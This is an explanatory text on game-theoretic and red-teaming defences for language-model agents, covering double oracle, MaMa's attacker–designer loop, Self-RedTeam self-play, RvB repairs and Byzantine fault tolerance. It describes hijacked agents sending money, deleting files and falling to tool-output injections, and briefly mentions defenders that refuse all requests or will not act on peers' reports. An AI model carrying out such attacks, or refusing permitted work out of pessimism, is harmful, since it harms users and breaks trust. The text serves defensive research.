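Revealing the probabilities doesn't hurt the defender in a zero-sum game, because the defender's minimax strategy is already chosen on the assumption that the attacker knows them. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, committing first can even help the side that does so, called the leader. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a small game in which each side wants a high payoff for itself. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

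| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays A, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower prefers D, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to playing A half the time and B otherwise, the follower still prefers D, and the leader gets 3.5. The leader can raise the probability of A to at most two-thirds before the follower prefers C. At two-thirds, the follower is indifferent between C and D, and the leader gets about 3.67 if the follower chooses D.

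The extra payoff depends on the follower replying as predicted. If the indifferent follower chooses C, the leader gets only 1.67, less than it would get without committing. A minimax strategy in a zero-sum game does not have this weakness, because an attacker's mistake cannot raise the defender's expected loss above the guaranteed maximum.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked out in 2006 how hard it is to compute the best commitment. Against one known type of attacker, the computation is fast. For each target, a linear program finds the defender's best probabilities among those that make the attacker prefer that target, and the defender picks the best of these solutions. With several types of attacker whom the defender cannot tell apart, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional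 Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends Conitzer and Sandholm's work to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

### The Los Angeles airport patrols

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of ARMOR, a program that chose where to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November they began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. The police could not guard everything, and an attacker could watch their routine before acting. Pita and colleagues therefore modelled the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game against several types of adversary, such as smugglers and terrorists, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability of appearing.

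In the largest game, the police could deploy their dogs in 784 ways, and each adversary could attack one of seven terminals or not attack. ARMOR's solver handled four types of adversary within 80 seconds, whereas an earlier method could not handle more than two in twenty minutes.

In a comparison using one day's data, three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams placed with equal probability at every terminal scored −1.47. These scores are payoffs inside the game, so they measure how well the solver met its own objective, not whether the airport became safer. Police made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled, but Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. The better argument for ARMOR is that police had previously opened a checkpoint one day and closed it the next. Anyone could learn that pattern, so replacing it was probably an improvement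 even if some of the payoffs were wrong.

Randomised checks work less well when attackers can fail without consequences. A man caught driving weapons into an airport does not get another try, but a stranger whose planted review fails can post another. If an attacker tries the web pages on ten separate jobs, the office's minimax strategy lets at least one attack through with probability 1 − (10/14)^10, or about 97%. The office would need to penalise failed attempts, for example by banning the account that posted the review, or check the web pages on every job.

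### An attack outside the model

Now suppose the office also lets customers upload documents, and nobody thought of uploads as a channel for attack. A successful attack through an upload causes a loss of 6. Under the old strategy, the office never checks uploads, so it loses the full 6, more than twice the loss it had calculated.

Once the office knows about the third channel, it can solve the game again. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of checking web pages, hotel messages and uploads. The solution makes the three losses equal:

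10(1 − p₁) = 4(1 − p₂) = 6(1 − p₃), with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

This gives probabilities of 19/31, 1/31 and 11/31, and a loss of 120/31, or about 3.87, on every channel. Learning that the channel exists has reduced the office's worst-case loss from 6 to 3.87 without hiring anyone.

An equilibrium strategy protects only against the moves in the model. ARMOR had the same limitation, since the adversaries in its model could attack only the roads or terminals on its list. A police force with a map of the airport may be able to tolerate this risk, but a defender facing open-ended attacks cannot write such a list.

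### Growing the list by best responses

The double oracle algorithm avoids writing the whole list in advance. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors. With 100 possible locations and two sensors, the opponent has 4,950 placements, too many for their earlier method to handle practically. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one side's best response to a given strategy of the other side. The algorithm works as follows:

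1. Give each side one strategy to start with.
2. Solve the small game in which each side may use only the strategies on its own list, alone or in a mixture.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's solution, searching the full game.
4. Add these responses to the lists and repeat. Stop when neither side can gain.

In the three-channel game, starting with web pages on both lists, the algorithm takes five rounds.

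| Round | Channels the office can check | Channels the attacker can use | Loss in the small game | Response added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web | Web | 0 | Attack uploads |
| 2 | Web | Web, uploads | 6 | Check uploads |
| 3 | Web, uploads | Web, uploads | 3.75 | Attack messages |
| 4 | Web, uploads | All three | 4 | Check messages |
| 5 | All three | All three | 3.87 | None |

The algorithm ends up listing everything in this example because it is so small, but in large games it often stops much earlier. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate.

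They also prove that the algorithm can be extremely slow. In one of their games, two players each choose a number, and the player with the larger number scores one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. The best new response is never more than one above the largest number found so far, so the largest number rises by at most one each round until it reaches the maximum, where the only equilibrium lies. With numbers of k binary digits, the description of the game grows in proportion to k, but the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to 2^k.

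The algorithm has to remember old strategies, because if each side in the two-channel game replied only to the other's latest move, they would cycle forever. The defender would check the web pages, the attacker would move to the messages, the defender would follow, and the attacker would return to the web pages. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that a standard way of training robust models can fail in this way. In their example, a simple linear classifier, alternating best responses may never settle even though a single, provably robust equilibrium exists.

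*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) applies a descendant of double oracle to agents that learn to send one another messages. It starts with a filter that screens these messages, but warns that the filter can quickly become ineffective once malicious agents know about it and adapt. The paper therefore treats the filter and the attackers as players in a zero-sum game and trains each against a growing collection of the other's strategies. Each side learns its responses rather than computing them exactly.

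With double oracle, the defender doesn't have to write the list, but the attacker's oracle must still be able to find the missing move. The office discovered uploads in the first round only because the search covered all three channels. An oracle that searched only web pages and hotel messages would have stopped at 2.86.

### Describing the attacker by powers

A defender can also define the attacker by what it can do, such as "write any text into one input" or "take over one agent", without naming any attack. The travel office cannot list every hostile text, but its programmers can list the inputs the software accepts and the tools each agent holds. The list of inputs would have included the uploads. Limits on tools then cap the damage from each input, which would give the office a defensible basis for figures like 10 and 4.

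*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) considers a system of N agents in which the attacker may change, in any way, the messages that one agent receives from fewer than half of the others, or fewer than (N − 1)/2. The defended agent takes many random samples of its incoming messages, works out an action from each sample, and combines these actions. If the samples are small enough, most contain no altered message. The resulting guarantee applies whatever algorithm the attacker uses, like the bounds for Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way.

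A list of an attacker's powers can still be incomplete. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a defence built on a two-player zero-sum game does not cover attacks in systems with more than two parties.

### When nobody knows which agents are corrupted

"Can take over one agent" leaves open which one. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, study a system of n agents in which an attacker may corrupt any group of up to k of them after deployment. For agents that share a goal, one can write the problem as

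max over π of (min over S with |S| ≤ k of (min over σ of V(π, S, σ)))

where π is the agents' joint policy, S is the corrupted group, σ is that group's behaviour and V is how well the system then does. The designer chooses π without knowing S or σ. A good π might have the payments agent demand the customer's own confirmation, in case the planner is the agent that has been taken over.

Nika and colleagues also allow agents with different goals. For this case, they define an adversarially robust Nash equilibrium, which takes possible corruption into account. They prove that one exists in general-sum Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their interests may partly conflict, but the proof does not mean that designers can find the equilibrium in a large system. They also give a practical training method that alternates between small steps that improve the agents and small steps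 that make the simulated corruption more damaging. The method made agents more resilient in both cooperative and partly competitive environments.

The number of possible corrupted groups grows quickly with the number of agents and the number that may be corrupted. The travel office has four agents, so if at most one is corrupted there are five cases, including the case where none is. With twenty agents and up to five corrupted, there are 21,700. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that training against each case separately is intractable, and that methods which try to cover them all often explore each one too little. Treating every agent as an adversary avoids having to consider each group but produces policies too pessimistic to be useful. In the travel office, agents trained that way might refuse to act on one another's reports.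 *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* offers a compromise in which one component learns when and where a failure would be most disruptive and a second simulates the faulty behaviour there.

### Weaker attackers and uncertain payoffs

Many real attackers do not play best responses. Zhu mentions models of people who follow rules of thumb, settle for an attack that is good enough, or think only a few steps ahead. Planning for the strongest attacker can waste effort against them. Suppose that 80% of the travel office's attackers copy an old trick and always use web pages, while the other 20% study the office's probabilities and respond optimally. In the original two-channel game, always checking the web pages then gives an average loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per attack, compared with 2.86 for the minimax strategy.

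Always checking the web pages is the best policy when more than two-sevenths of the attackers are copiers. But if the copiers learn or buy a better tool, the average loss rises towards 4. The lower figure is therefore a reasonable target for an office that watches its losses and can change its schedule quickly, but a poor one if a single successful attack would be ruinous.

ARMOR made this trade-off explicit by modeling several adversary types. In a test with two types, its recommended probabilities barely changed as the assumed share of each type varied from 10% to 90%, so a wrong estimate within that range would have mattered little. A wrong estimate could matter more for the travel office, because its best policy switches abruptly at two-sevenths.

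The defender may also misjudge the damage. If an attack through hotel messages really does damage of 8, the office's original minimax strategy loses 8 × 10/14, or about 5.71, on that channel. Had the office known this, it could have checked the web pages with probability 10/18 and limited the loss to about 4.44. If the office knows only that the damage is between 4 and 8, it can plan for 8 and still lose at most about 4.44, though it will lose more than necessary if the true damage is 4.

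Sometimes the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) represent this uncertainty as a continuous range of attacker types, one for each possible objective. They then group the attackers' policies to obtain a game with finitely many types.

### Finding the best response in language

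All these methods require finding the best response, or at least bounding it. In some settings this is easy. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can tamper with a learning agent's surroundings, observations, actions or rewards, and shows that the attacker's task is a standard planning problem, which known methods solve in polynomial time. An attacker who writes text to a language model has no comparable method, because there are too many possible texts to search and a small change in wording can change the model's behaviour unpredictably.

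In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) make the defender the leader in a conversation with someone trying to get a model to break its safety rules. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the full equilibrium over an unbounded space of prompts. Their defence instead simulates an attacker trying variations on the conversation so far, and blocks regions where the simulated attacks succeed. The goal is a local equilibrium, in which the current prompt fails and the average success rate of nearby variations is below a small number ε.

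This average is much weaker than a minimax guarantee. If 1,000 variations are equally likely and their average success rate is 1%, ten of them could work every time. An attacker playing a best response would use one of those ten. The condition also covers only the neighbourhood of the current conversation, and an attacker can start a new conversation.

A language model can also search for the attacker's best response. In *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026), the attacker may overwrite a set number of agents, and the search lasts 25 rounds. Like any search, it can miss more damaging attacks, so the worst attack it finds is not an upper limit on the damage.

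## The case for putting automated attackers into design and training

Searching for the attacker's best response can improve a defence even if the search misses some attacks. One program attacks the system, another revises the system to stop the most damaging attacks, and the first then attacks the new version. Supporters argue that this loop finds weaknesses no designer would think to list, before a real attacker does. Researchers have used it to redesign whole systems of agents, retrain models, and repair software and filters.

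### MaMa: redesigning a system against its worst known attacks

MaMa applies the loop to a complete multi-agent system, which Nöther and colleagues describe as a triple (A, T, G). A is the set of agents, each with a name, a description, standing instructions and assigned tools. T is the set of tools, and the communication graph G determines which agents can message each other directly. Giving the travel office a second planner would change A, and letting its web reader message the payments agent directly would change G.

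The attacker may overwrite the instructions of ε agents and coordinate them, but cannot alter the tools or the graph. Let q be the quality of a run and s its safety. The designer commits to a design β, the attacker replies with the corrupted version α that has the lowest expected safety, and the designer therefore looks for

max over β of E[q(run of β) + η · s(run of α)]

where η is the weight on safety, set to 1 in the experiments. The formula counts quality only when nobody is attacking, and the attacker ignores quality altogether. A corrupted planner that simply books nothing would not lower the score, although the customer would have nowhere to sleep.

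Language models play both sides. The attacking model, called the Meta-Adversary, works through an inner loop:

1. It reads the design and the five most damaging attacks found so far, then proposes a new attack by choosing an agent and writing new instructions for it.
2. Software checks that the attack is valid and swaps in the corrupted agent.
3. The system runs, and a judge model rates its safety from 1 (worst) to 5.
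4. After 25 attacks, the loop returns the five with the lowest ratings.

The designing model, called the Meta-Agent, works through an outer loop of 25 rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks an earlier design from an archive. It usually favours high-scoring designs, but picks at random 30% of the time so it can return to ideas that scored badly at first. The Meta-Agent reads comments on that design's quality and the five worst attacks against it, and makes one change, such as adding an agent or writing a new tool. The new design then goes through the inner loop, and its scores go into the archive. At the end, MaMa returns the design with the highest total for quality and safety.

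Nöther and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the Meta-Agent and Qwen3 32B as the Meta-Adversary, because refusals interfered with using GPT-5.1 for both roles. The agents inside the systems ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The initial systems had two common defences, least privilege and a filter that removes tools a task does not need. The table shows safety ratings in four settings with one compromised agent.

| Setting | Initial system, no attack | Initial system, attacked | MaMa's design, attacked |
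|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Each figure is the average of the five least safe runs, out of 25 for the initial systems. One corrupted agent was enough to make the initial systems send large sums to a bank account, plan trips into disaster areas, and run code that deleted the user's files. MaMa's designs recovered most of the lost safety. Without an attack, their quality stayed about the same in travel planning and rose in the other three settings. The safety ratings seem reasonable, since the judge agreed closely with human ratings of 50 runs (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

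### The designs it found

In one of the paper's examples, the planner could send unfiltered instructions to the agents that act. The Meta-Agent placed a safety agent between them, and attacks on the planner stopped working. The Meta-Adversary then attacked the acting agents instead, with less success.

The best designs often require one agent to request an action, a second to draft it, and a third to approve it. In the travel office, the planner could request a payment, the payments agent could fill in the form, and a new approver could compare the form with the customer's order. Banks have long divided duties among their staff this way, but the loop produced this design without anyone suggesting it for these systems. Other designs have agents watch one another and repair damage afterwards. When one system sent spam, for instance, its other agents followed up with an apology, which may be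 enough for spam but would not undo the leak of a passport number.

How much protection an approver gives depends on how the design enforces the approval. MaMa's Meta-Agent can write code, so it could make the payment tool run only when an approval is on record. If only the approver can write that record, a corrupted payments agent cannot pay on its own, whatever its instructions are. This bounded guarantee would not depend on how thorough the search was. But MaMa also offers agents a shared notepad whose save function can overwrite existing notes. An approval kept there gives no protection against an agent that has this function. An approval that is only requested in the agents' instructions is weaker still.

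### Attacks that the design search did not use

Nöther and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, which was whether the designs resist other kinds of attack. They tried targeted attacks and injections in tool outputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker must get a particular agent to perform a particular harmful action, and a fixed rule decides whether the attack succeeded. One comparison system used "guardian agents", which intercept messages and tool calls and abort the run if they see a malicious action. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

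| Setting | Targeted: initial defences | Targeted: guardian agents | Targeted: MaMa | Injection: initial defences | Injection: guardian agents | Injection: MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.5 | 52.4 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Personal assistant | 39.5 | 30.6 | 15.0 | 46.3 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| Financial articles | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Code generation | 46.7 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

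MaMa has the lowest rate against targeted attacks in every row, and by a wide margin in three. For financial articles, it leads guardian agents by half a percentage point, with standard deviations of more than two points, so the two are effectively tied. The zero rates for injection attacks in the same row are weak evidence about any of the defences, because those agents called their tools only at the end of a run, when an injection came too late.

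MaMa was the best defence against injections in every setting except code generation, where a much simpler defence did best. The simpler defence told the agents to treat everything between special markers as data, and 7.9% of injections succeeded. The difference between the two is small and may be noise, but MaMa's elaborate design brought no visible benefit there.

Nöther and colleagues suggest in a summary of the work that a system able to withstand direct control of an agent will probably withstand weaker, real-world attacks, and that MaMa produces "general safety improvements". The travel results support this, but the argument doesn't cover injections that reach several agents. Although controlling one agent is more powerful than misleading it with an injection, several agents may read the same poisoned web page. The injection can then mislead more agents than the design allowed for,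 without completely controlling any of them. In the personal assistant, almost a quarter of injections still succeeded.

The designs also kept their ratings when other models ran the agents or the attack. Across four settings, four agent models and two attacker models, average safety under the five strongest attacks ranged from 3.73 to 4.93. The comparison covers only MaMa's designs, so it cannot show how much of this safety comes from the designs and how much from the newer models. Most designs stayed safe until the attacker controlled more than three agents. Safety then fell steeply, which is unsurprising because the attacker often controlled over half the system by that point.

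Designing for several compromised agents from the start has a drawback. The next table compares MaMa's designs for one, two and three compromised agents.

| Setting | Quality: one | Quality: two | Quality: three | Safety: one | Safety: two | Safety: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Personal assistant | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
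| Financial articles | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Code generation | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that designing for more adversaries gives safer systems of lower quality. Quality clearly falls, severely so for the personal assistant. The gain in safety is less clear, since designs for three compromised agents were less safe than designs for one in two of the four settings. However, the scores may not be strictly comparable. If the designs for three were also tested against three compromised agents, even an equal safety score would be an achievement.

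The search took two to five days per setting on two high-end graphics processors, with about $72 in fees for OpenAI's models. An office that handles customers' money could afford this once, but it would have to repeat at least part of the search whenever it added a tool or changed a model, because the old attacks and ratings would be out of date.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

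MaMa rearranges agents but leaves their underlying model as easy to deceive as before. Self-play training tries to change the model itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

As attacker, the model rewrites the requests it is given, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests. The model reasons privately before acting in either role. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win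 by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model after each batch of exchanges.

The experiments give some reason to train both the attacker and the defender. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks came to use a single tactic. When both trained through self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks made it nearly perfect on that set but less effective against other attacks. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, disguised harmful requests in one large collection succeeded 74.2% of the time before this training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. On a collection of role-playing attacks, the success rate was about 10% after either method.

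In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the researchers, reported that harmful outputs fell by up to 95% while refusals rose by only 5%. The 95% matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B on undisguised harmful requests, where harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For the four models with ordinary safety training, the average improvement across the paper's safety measures was between 33% and 45%, and refusals rose only slightly. A fifth model, whose safety training had been removed, went from answering 99.2% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests to 80.6%.

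All five were single chat models that had no tools and did not work with other agents. The "multi-agent" in the talk's title refers to the attacker and the defender, so the results do not show how a planning agent trained this way would treat a poisoned report from a web-reading agent.

Other projects have taken self-play closer to that case. *Evo-MARL* (2025) trains all the working agents in a multi-agent system together against evolving attacks, so that each agent learns to defend itself. It reports gains in reasoning and creative writing as well as safety. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) first teaches its attackers known ways of getting models to break their rules, then trains attackers and defenders together. The attackers are taught first because defenders would learn little from unskilled attacks.

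Two projects from autumn 2026 study agents that use tools. The attacker in *CoDeL* (2026) uses tree search to develop injections, and the defender trains on tool outputs both with and without them, so it must also learn to continue its task when there is no injection. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender jointly and compares the result with training against an attacker that has stopped learning. This comparison isolates the benefit of an attacker that adapts during training.

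*MAGIC* (2026) uses two separate models and freezes one while it trains the other. The defender learns to answer the current attacker's prompts, and the attacker then learns to beat the updated defender. Balcan and colleagues proved that this kind of alternation can cycle. Their proof covers only simple classifiers, but it is a reason to keep testing a new defender against old attacks.

### Repairing the system without retraining it

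A defender can also build up repairs to the system around the models without changing the models themselves. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a "red" agent that attacks with a "blue" agent that fixes what the attack exposed. The red agent then attacks the repaired system, and neither agent's model changes between rounds.

Their first target was a pharmacy management web application with ten selected vulnerabilities. After five rounds, the blue agent had fixed 90% of them. Huang and colleagues counted a repair only if the attack failed and the application still worked. The second condition matters because deleting a vulnerable page also stops the attack. RvB's repairs never broke the service, whereas those of a comparison system whose agents cooperated without the adversarial rounds broke it in up to 60% of cases. Huang and colleagues credit the red agent's precise reports, which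 let the blue agent fix the vulnerable code without disturbing the rest.

The second target was a filter protecting a chat model. It stopped none of the red agent's attacks at first and 45% of the new ones in the fourth round, so over half still got through. The red agent's average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to about 11. Later filters also handled earlier attacks better than the previous filters had, so the new rules did not displace the old ones. One likely reason for the difference from the pharmacy is that a patch can permanently remove a software flaw, while an attacker can still look for another wording after a new filter rule is added. Neither target was a multi-agent system.

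Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, also stores past attacks, both prompts that broke the model's safety rules and prompts that succeeded in the agent's simulations. It blocks any new prompt very close in meaning to a stored one. Han and Zhu tested it on DeepSeek-V3 against an attacker that uses past successes to guide its search. The table shows the average number of successful attacks.

| Attacker's attempts | Without the defence | With the defence | Reduction |
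|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defence halves the damage from the guided attacker at 200 attempts, but its benefit shrinks as the attacker keeps going. Against an attacker that searches without guidance, the reduction stays between 76% and 79%. The averages come from only five runs and vary a good deal, so the trend is only suggestive. Results also differ between models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the defence reduced the guided attacker's successes by only about 20% at 100 attempts. Han and Zhu tested single models and leave multi-agent systems to future work. They infer from the low number of blocked prompts that ordinary users would lose little, but the attacker wrote those prompts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

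### How far the strongest attack found can fall short

The strongest attack found gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, and the worst case can be much worse. Nöther and colleagues compared six models as the Meta-Adversary in the travel setting. With Mistral 7B, the average safety rating under the five strongest attacks was 4.84, which looks almost perfect, so a designer who had only Mistral would have seen little reason to change the system. The rating was 3.9 with GPT-5-mini, 2.68 with Llama 3.3 and 2.2 with Gemma 3 27B.

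This matters more when the loop also uses the bound to choose which design to keep. Suppose the travel office has two designs. The worst attack found against the first costs 200 euros, and the worst found against the second costs 300, so the loop keeps the first. If the true worst cases are 5,000 and 400 euros, the loop has kept the worse design because its worst attacks were harder to find.

Trying many designs makes such mistakes more likely. If one attack attempt in fifty would reveal a serious flaw, 25 independent attempts on a design would miss it with probability 0.98^25, or about 60%. If all 25 designs shared the flaw, about 15 would appear free of it, and the loop would favour one of those.

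Each of MaMa's attempts builds on earlier results, which should help. Nöther and colleagues also found that running more than 25 attacks rarely turned up anything worse, but that shows only the limit of this particular attacker. When they tested the finished code-generation design with Gemma as the attacker instead of Qwen, its safety rating fell from 4.63 to 4.00. In travel planning the rating rose slightly, so neither attacker is stronger in every setting. A cautious designer would keep at least one attacking model out of the design loop, then give it a larger budget to attack the final system.

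Chance can distort the scores in the other direction. Each attack runs only once during the design search, so a low rating may reflect bad luck in that run. Repeating the strongest attacks would show which ones work reliably, and only those give a trustworthy lower bound.

### What the equilibrium proof covers

Self-play seems to avoid this problem, because Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium. In their game, the defender tries to maximise a reward and the attacker to minimise it. A harmful answer earns −1, and a safe one, including a refusal, earns at least 0.

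Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still produces a harmful answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and force the reward down to −1, so the equilibrium reward cannot be higher than −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0. The defender could therefore do better by switching, which is impossible at equilibrium, so no such prompt can exist.

The proof is short and does not require listing the prompts, but it does not show how to reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as "not a guarantee of convergence to one". Jaques is also more careful than the title of the talk, claiming only that the game points towards a provably safe model. "Safe" here means that the judge model rates the answer as safe, so a harmful answer that the judge misses does not count against the defender.

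The proof also assumes that the answer to each prompt is fixed, whereas language models usually choose among possible answers at random. For example, an equilibrium with an average reward of 0 can include a prompt that the attacker never sends, to which the defender would give an excellent answer (+1) half the time and a harmful one (−1) the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt because its average reward is also 0, and the defender loses nothing because the prompt never comes. The equilibrium therefore holds even though half the answers to that prompt would be harmful. With random answers, the proof guarantees only that no prompt has a negative average reward.

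The penalty for refusing harmless requests creates another difficulty. Liu and colleagues account for it by restricting the game to defenders that do not refuse such requests, and they state that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction rules out. One could substitute a defender that refuses all harmful requests and no harmless ones, but that assumes a model can always tell the two apart, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve.

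The trained models are still some way from the ideal. Liu and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with methods that adapt their prompts to the model. After self-play training, PAIR, which refines a single prompt over several tries, still succeeded 11% to 19% of the time. AutoDAN, which searches for effective wording by optimisation, succeeded 11% to 45% of the time. Both send the kind of single prompt that the theorem covers. Other judges scored these attacks, so some successes may reflect disagreement between judges, but a defender that answered every prompt safely should not produce rates this high.

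Attackers can also use methods that the training game did not include. Each exchange in training consisted of one prompt and one answer, but X-Teaming uses cooperating agents to plan an attack over a whole conversation. It succeeded against 76% to 88% of its targets before the training and 62% to 80% afterwards.

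## The case for tolerating compromised agents

An attacker may find an input that nobody tried, however long a designer spends searching for attacks and training agents to resist them. Advocates of fault tolerance therefore assume that an attacker already controls some of the agents, and add enough redundancy for the honest ones to reach the right result anyway. The designer doesn't have to recognise the attack or know which agents it reached.

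The hardest participant to tolerate is a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different peers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes computers as generals around an enemy city and the faulty ones as traitors. Lamport thought the problem deserved wide attention, and the popularity of Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle had shown him that a story would attract it.

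### Why three agents are too few

In the travel office, the planner orders the booking and payments agents either to go ahead with a trip or to cancel it. Honest agents must act on the same order, or the office may pay for a room that nobody booked. If the planner is honest, they must also act on the order it sent. A compromised planner might send them different orders, so the two agents tell each other which order they received.

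Suppose the payments agent receives "go ahead" from the planner, while the booking agent reports that it received "cancel". There are two possible explanations:

- The planner is honest and sent "go ahead" to both. The booking agent is compromised and is lying.
- The planner is compromised and sent a different order to each. The booking agent is honest.

The payments agent sees exactly the same messages in both cases. It must go ahead in the first, because an honest planner told it to, so it must also go ahead in the second. By the same reasoning, the booking agent must cancel whenever the planner sends it "cancel", whatever the payments agent reports. In the second case, then, one honest agent pays and the other cancels, and no rule for combining the messages can prevent this. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field, but an earlier paper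 of theirs contains a rigorous proof.

A fourth agent solves the problem. The planner now sends its order to the web reader as well, and each of the three recipients passes on what it received to the other two. Each recipient then follows the majority of its three values. If the planner is honest and one recipient lies, each honest recipient has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the planner is the liar, the other three honestly relay what it sent them, so they all have the same three values and the same majority.

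The general rule is that n agents can withstand up to f Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

To see why, consider what would follow if six agents could withstand two traitors. Three agents could then each simulate two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the simulated agents, so the three could withstand a traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also give an algorithm that works whenever the condition holds, but passing on one order takes 9 messages among four agents and 156 among seven.

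Digital signatures remove the bound. If the planner signs its orders and nobody can forge its signature, the booking agent can show the payments agent the signed "cancel". Both then have contradictory orders signed by the planner, so they know the planner is at fault. With signed messages, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm can handle any number of traitors. But a signature doesn't make an order a good one, since a hijacked planner can sign whatever the attacker wants.

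### What the guarantee assumes

Someone has to choose f, the number of compromised agents the system is designed to tolerate, before the attack. A group of seven agents can withstand two Byzantine members, but the theorem can't be used to judge whether an attacker will take over two or five. Chu warns that one compromised agent can take over a whole network through the trust its peers place in it, in which case any fixed f would eventually be too low.

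The agents must also be able to identify one another. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that it can detect a missing message. An attacker who can add agents under new names can exceed any f, the number of compromised agents the system can tolerate, so an open marketplace of agents needs some control over who joins.

The network also needs enough connections. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a classical result that f must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. The travel office has a connectivity of 1 because it has a star layout, and removing the planner disconnects everyone else. It therefore cannot tolerate even one Byzantine agent, although it has the four agents that the bound requires. The solution above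 works only if all four can message each other directly.

Finally, agreement is useful only if the honest agents are correct. Four honest agents that misread the price the same way will agree on the wrong price. Honest language models may also word the same correct answer differently, and a program that counts identical texts would then find no majority. Voting works best on outputs that software can compare or check, such as a payee or the solution to an equation.

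Some designs need fewer agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses 2f + 1 agents and a majority vote, and justifies the lower number by treating a model's mistakes as accidents, not attacks. That number could also be enough against adversaries if a trustworthy program collects one vote from each agent. No agent can then send different votes to different peers, and f + 1 honest votes for the same answer outnumber f hostile ones. A company that runs all its own agents can often provide such a program, but it must protect the program because an attacker who controls it can choose the result.

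### Language models that fail to agree

The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but a group of language models told to reach agreement may not follow one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests this with a deliberately easy task. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent announces a number and a justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents finish with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

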